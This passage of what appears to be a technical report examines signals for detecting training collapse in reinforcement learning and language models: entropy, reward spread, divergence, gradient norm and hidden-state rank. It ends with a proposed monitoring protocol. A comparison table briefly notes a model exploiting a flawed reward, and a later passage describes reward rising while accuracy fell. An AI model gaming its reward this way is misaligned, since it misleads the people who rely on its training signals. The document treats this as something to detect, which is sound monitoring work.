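The study set these thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze them, and tested the rule once on 14 other runs. The rule detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised at most one false alarm in the 11 healthy runs. Requiring all three conditions avoided the false alarms that entropy alone would have raised.

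The sample is small. The combined rule detected all three collapses and raised one false alarm in 11 runs, but these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent and a true false-alarm rate as high as 36 per cent (one-sided 95 per cent limits). Two of the healthy runs had also helped motivate the rule, and the study never applied it to five later collapses. The study measured lead times to the point where success settled near zero, so performance had begun to decline earlier.

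The rule can also detect only failures in which episodes reach the length limit. It could not have detected the collapse of two larger agents, trained with a different method, whose episodes did not reach that limit. It requires a measure of prediction accuracy, so it applies only to agents that make predictions.

The rule does not use any measure of hidden states. Simple descriptions of behaviour were also informative. A collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one.

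### Signals that training already produces

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually monitor several signals together. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) advises first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length when entropy collapses and then explodes. For mixture-of-experts models, it recommends checking the largest probability ratio, routing entropy and the load on each expert.

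Reward spread is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a spread of 0.5. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the spread is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The average reward distinguishes these two cases.

Divergence from the base model measures how much more probability the current model assigns to its own answers than the base model does, usually as an average difference in log-probability. The gradient norm is the overall size of the update computed from the training data. The table compares these signals with hidden-state rank.

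| Signal | Healthy change that could cause a false alarm | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Falls as a model masters a task | PPO agents that had begun to act at random |
| Reward spread | Falls to zero when every attempt succeeds | A model that exploits a flawed reward |
| Divergence from base model | Rises as the model learns | Repetitive text that the base model also finds probable |
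| Gradient norm | Jumps on an unusual batch | The FlashAttention fault, 4,000 steps before the loss rose |
| Effective rank of hidden states | Falls late in normal pre-training | Vision networks that lost information while their rank rose |

Every signal in the table can mislead on its own, so low specificity is not unique to effective rank. But none of these trials tested whether effective rank adds information beyond the other four signals.

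Even the reward can be misleading. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Regular tests on held-out tasks would detect the drop in accuracy directly.

Huang and colleagues list signals commonly tracked in large training runs, including gradient and parameter norms, attention entropy, the largest attention score and router similarity. Hidden-state rank is not on their list. The developers of Kimi K2 tracked the largest attention score, and those of LongCat-Flash tracked router similarity. Some companies may record rank without publishing it, but the public evidence reviewed here does not show that any developer relies on it to decide when to intervene.

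### Samples and computation

Li and colleagues used about 10,000 texts per checkpoint to get stable spectra. At 512 tokens per text, each measurement requires running the model on 5.1 million tokens. Running a model takes roughly a third of the computation of training it on the same text, so each measurement takes as much computation as training on about 1.7 million tokens. A thousand measurements during a run of 4 trillion tokens would add about 0.04 per cent to the computation. The added share is larger in short post-training runs, where measuring after every update could be impractical.

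For 10,000 vectors with 4,096 dimensions, computing the spectrum takes far less work than running a model with billions of parameters on the texts. Storing the vectors takes about 164 megabytes.

Fewer texts may be enough to detect a change. Under Chun and colleagues' approximation for the participation ratio, a true value of 100 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions would be estimated at about 97 with 10,000 texts and 82 with 500. If the true value fell to 50, the estimate from 500 texts would fall to about 45. The smaller sample gives a worse estimate of the dimension but still shows most of the drop, provided the same texts are used every time. Effective rank could easily be checked in a similar way by repeating the measurement on random subsets of the texts.

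For the SIGMA score, Gu and colleagues derive a required sample size of roughly $(z\sigma/\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence and $\sigma$ depends on the distribution of the vectors. If the vectors are Gaussian with 384 dimensions, $\sigma$ is about 27.7, and an error of 1 requires about 2,950 answers. The score changes by far more than 1 between generations in their experiments, so collecting more answers would not by itself make it a reliable warning.

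### A monitoring protocol

The evidence justifies recording hidden-state geometry as an experiment alongside ordinary monitoring, but not stopping a run because of it. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. **Record the inexpensive signals at every step.** These include loss, token entropy, gradient norm and response length. For reinforcement learning, add the average reward, reward spread and divergence from the base model.
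2. **Test behaviour at regular intervals.** Sample several answers to each of a fixed set of held-out prompts, then measure accuracy, repetition and the number of different correct answers.
3. **Measure geometry on fixed texts.** Include material from earlier tasks as well as the current one. Keep the layers, text lengths and formulas the same, and report effective rank and participation ratio after centring, along with the raw average cosine.
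4. **Learn what healthy runs look like.** Use runs with similar settings, because batch size and weight decay can change rank without a matching change in performance. Compare each run with healthy runs at the same stage of training.
5. **Fix the alarm and the definition of failure in advance.** Set the false-alarm rate for a whole run, not for each check. An alarm with a 1 per cent chance of firing at each of 100 independent checks would go off in 63 per cent of healthy runs.
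6. **Respond to an alarm with a test.** Save a checkpoint, repeat the measurement and run a larger behavioural evaluation. Change the training only if that evaluation also finds a problem.
7. **Compare two alarms on new runs.** One uses only the signals from the first two steps, and the other also uses geometry. Set both to the same false-alarm rate, then compare how many failures they detect and how early.

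The last step needs many runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an alarm goes off in fewer than 5 per cent of healthy runs, researchers would need 59 healthy runs with no false alarms. That many runs is unrealistic for the largest models but feasible for small models and short post-training runs, where researchers can also cause failures deliberately. Developers would need to retest any threshold found this way before applying it to a much larger model.
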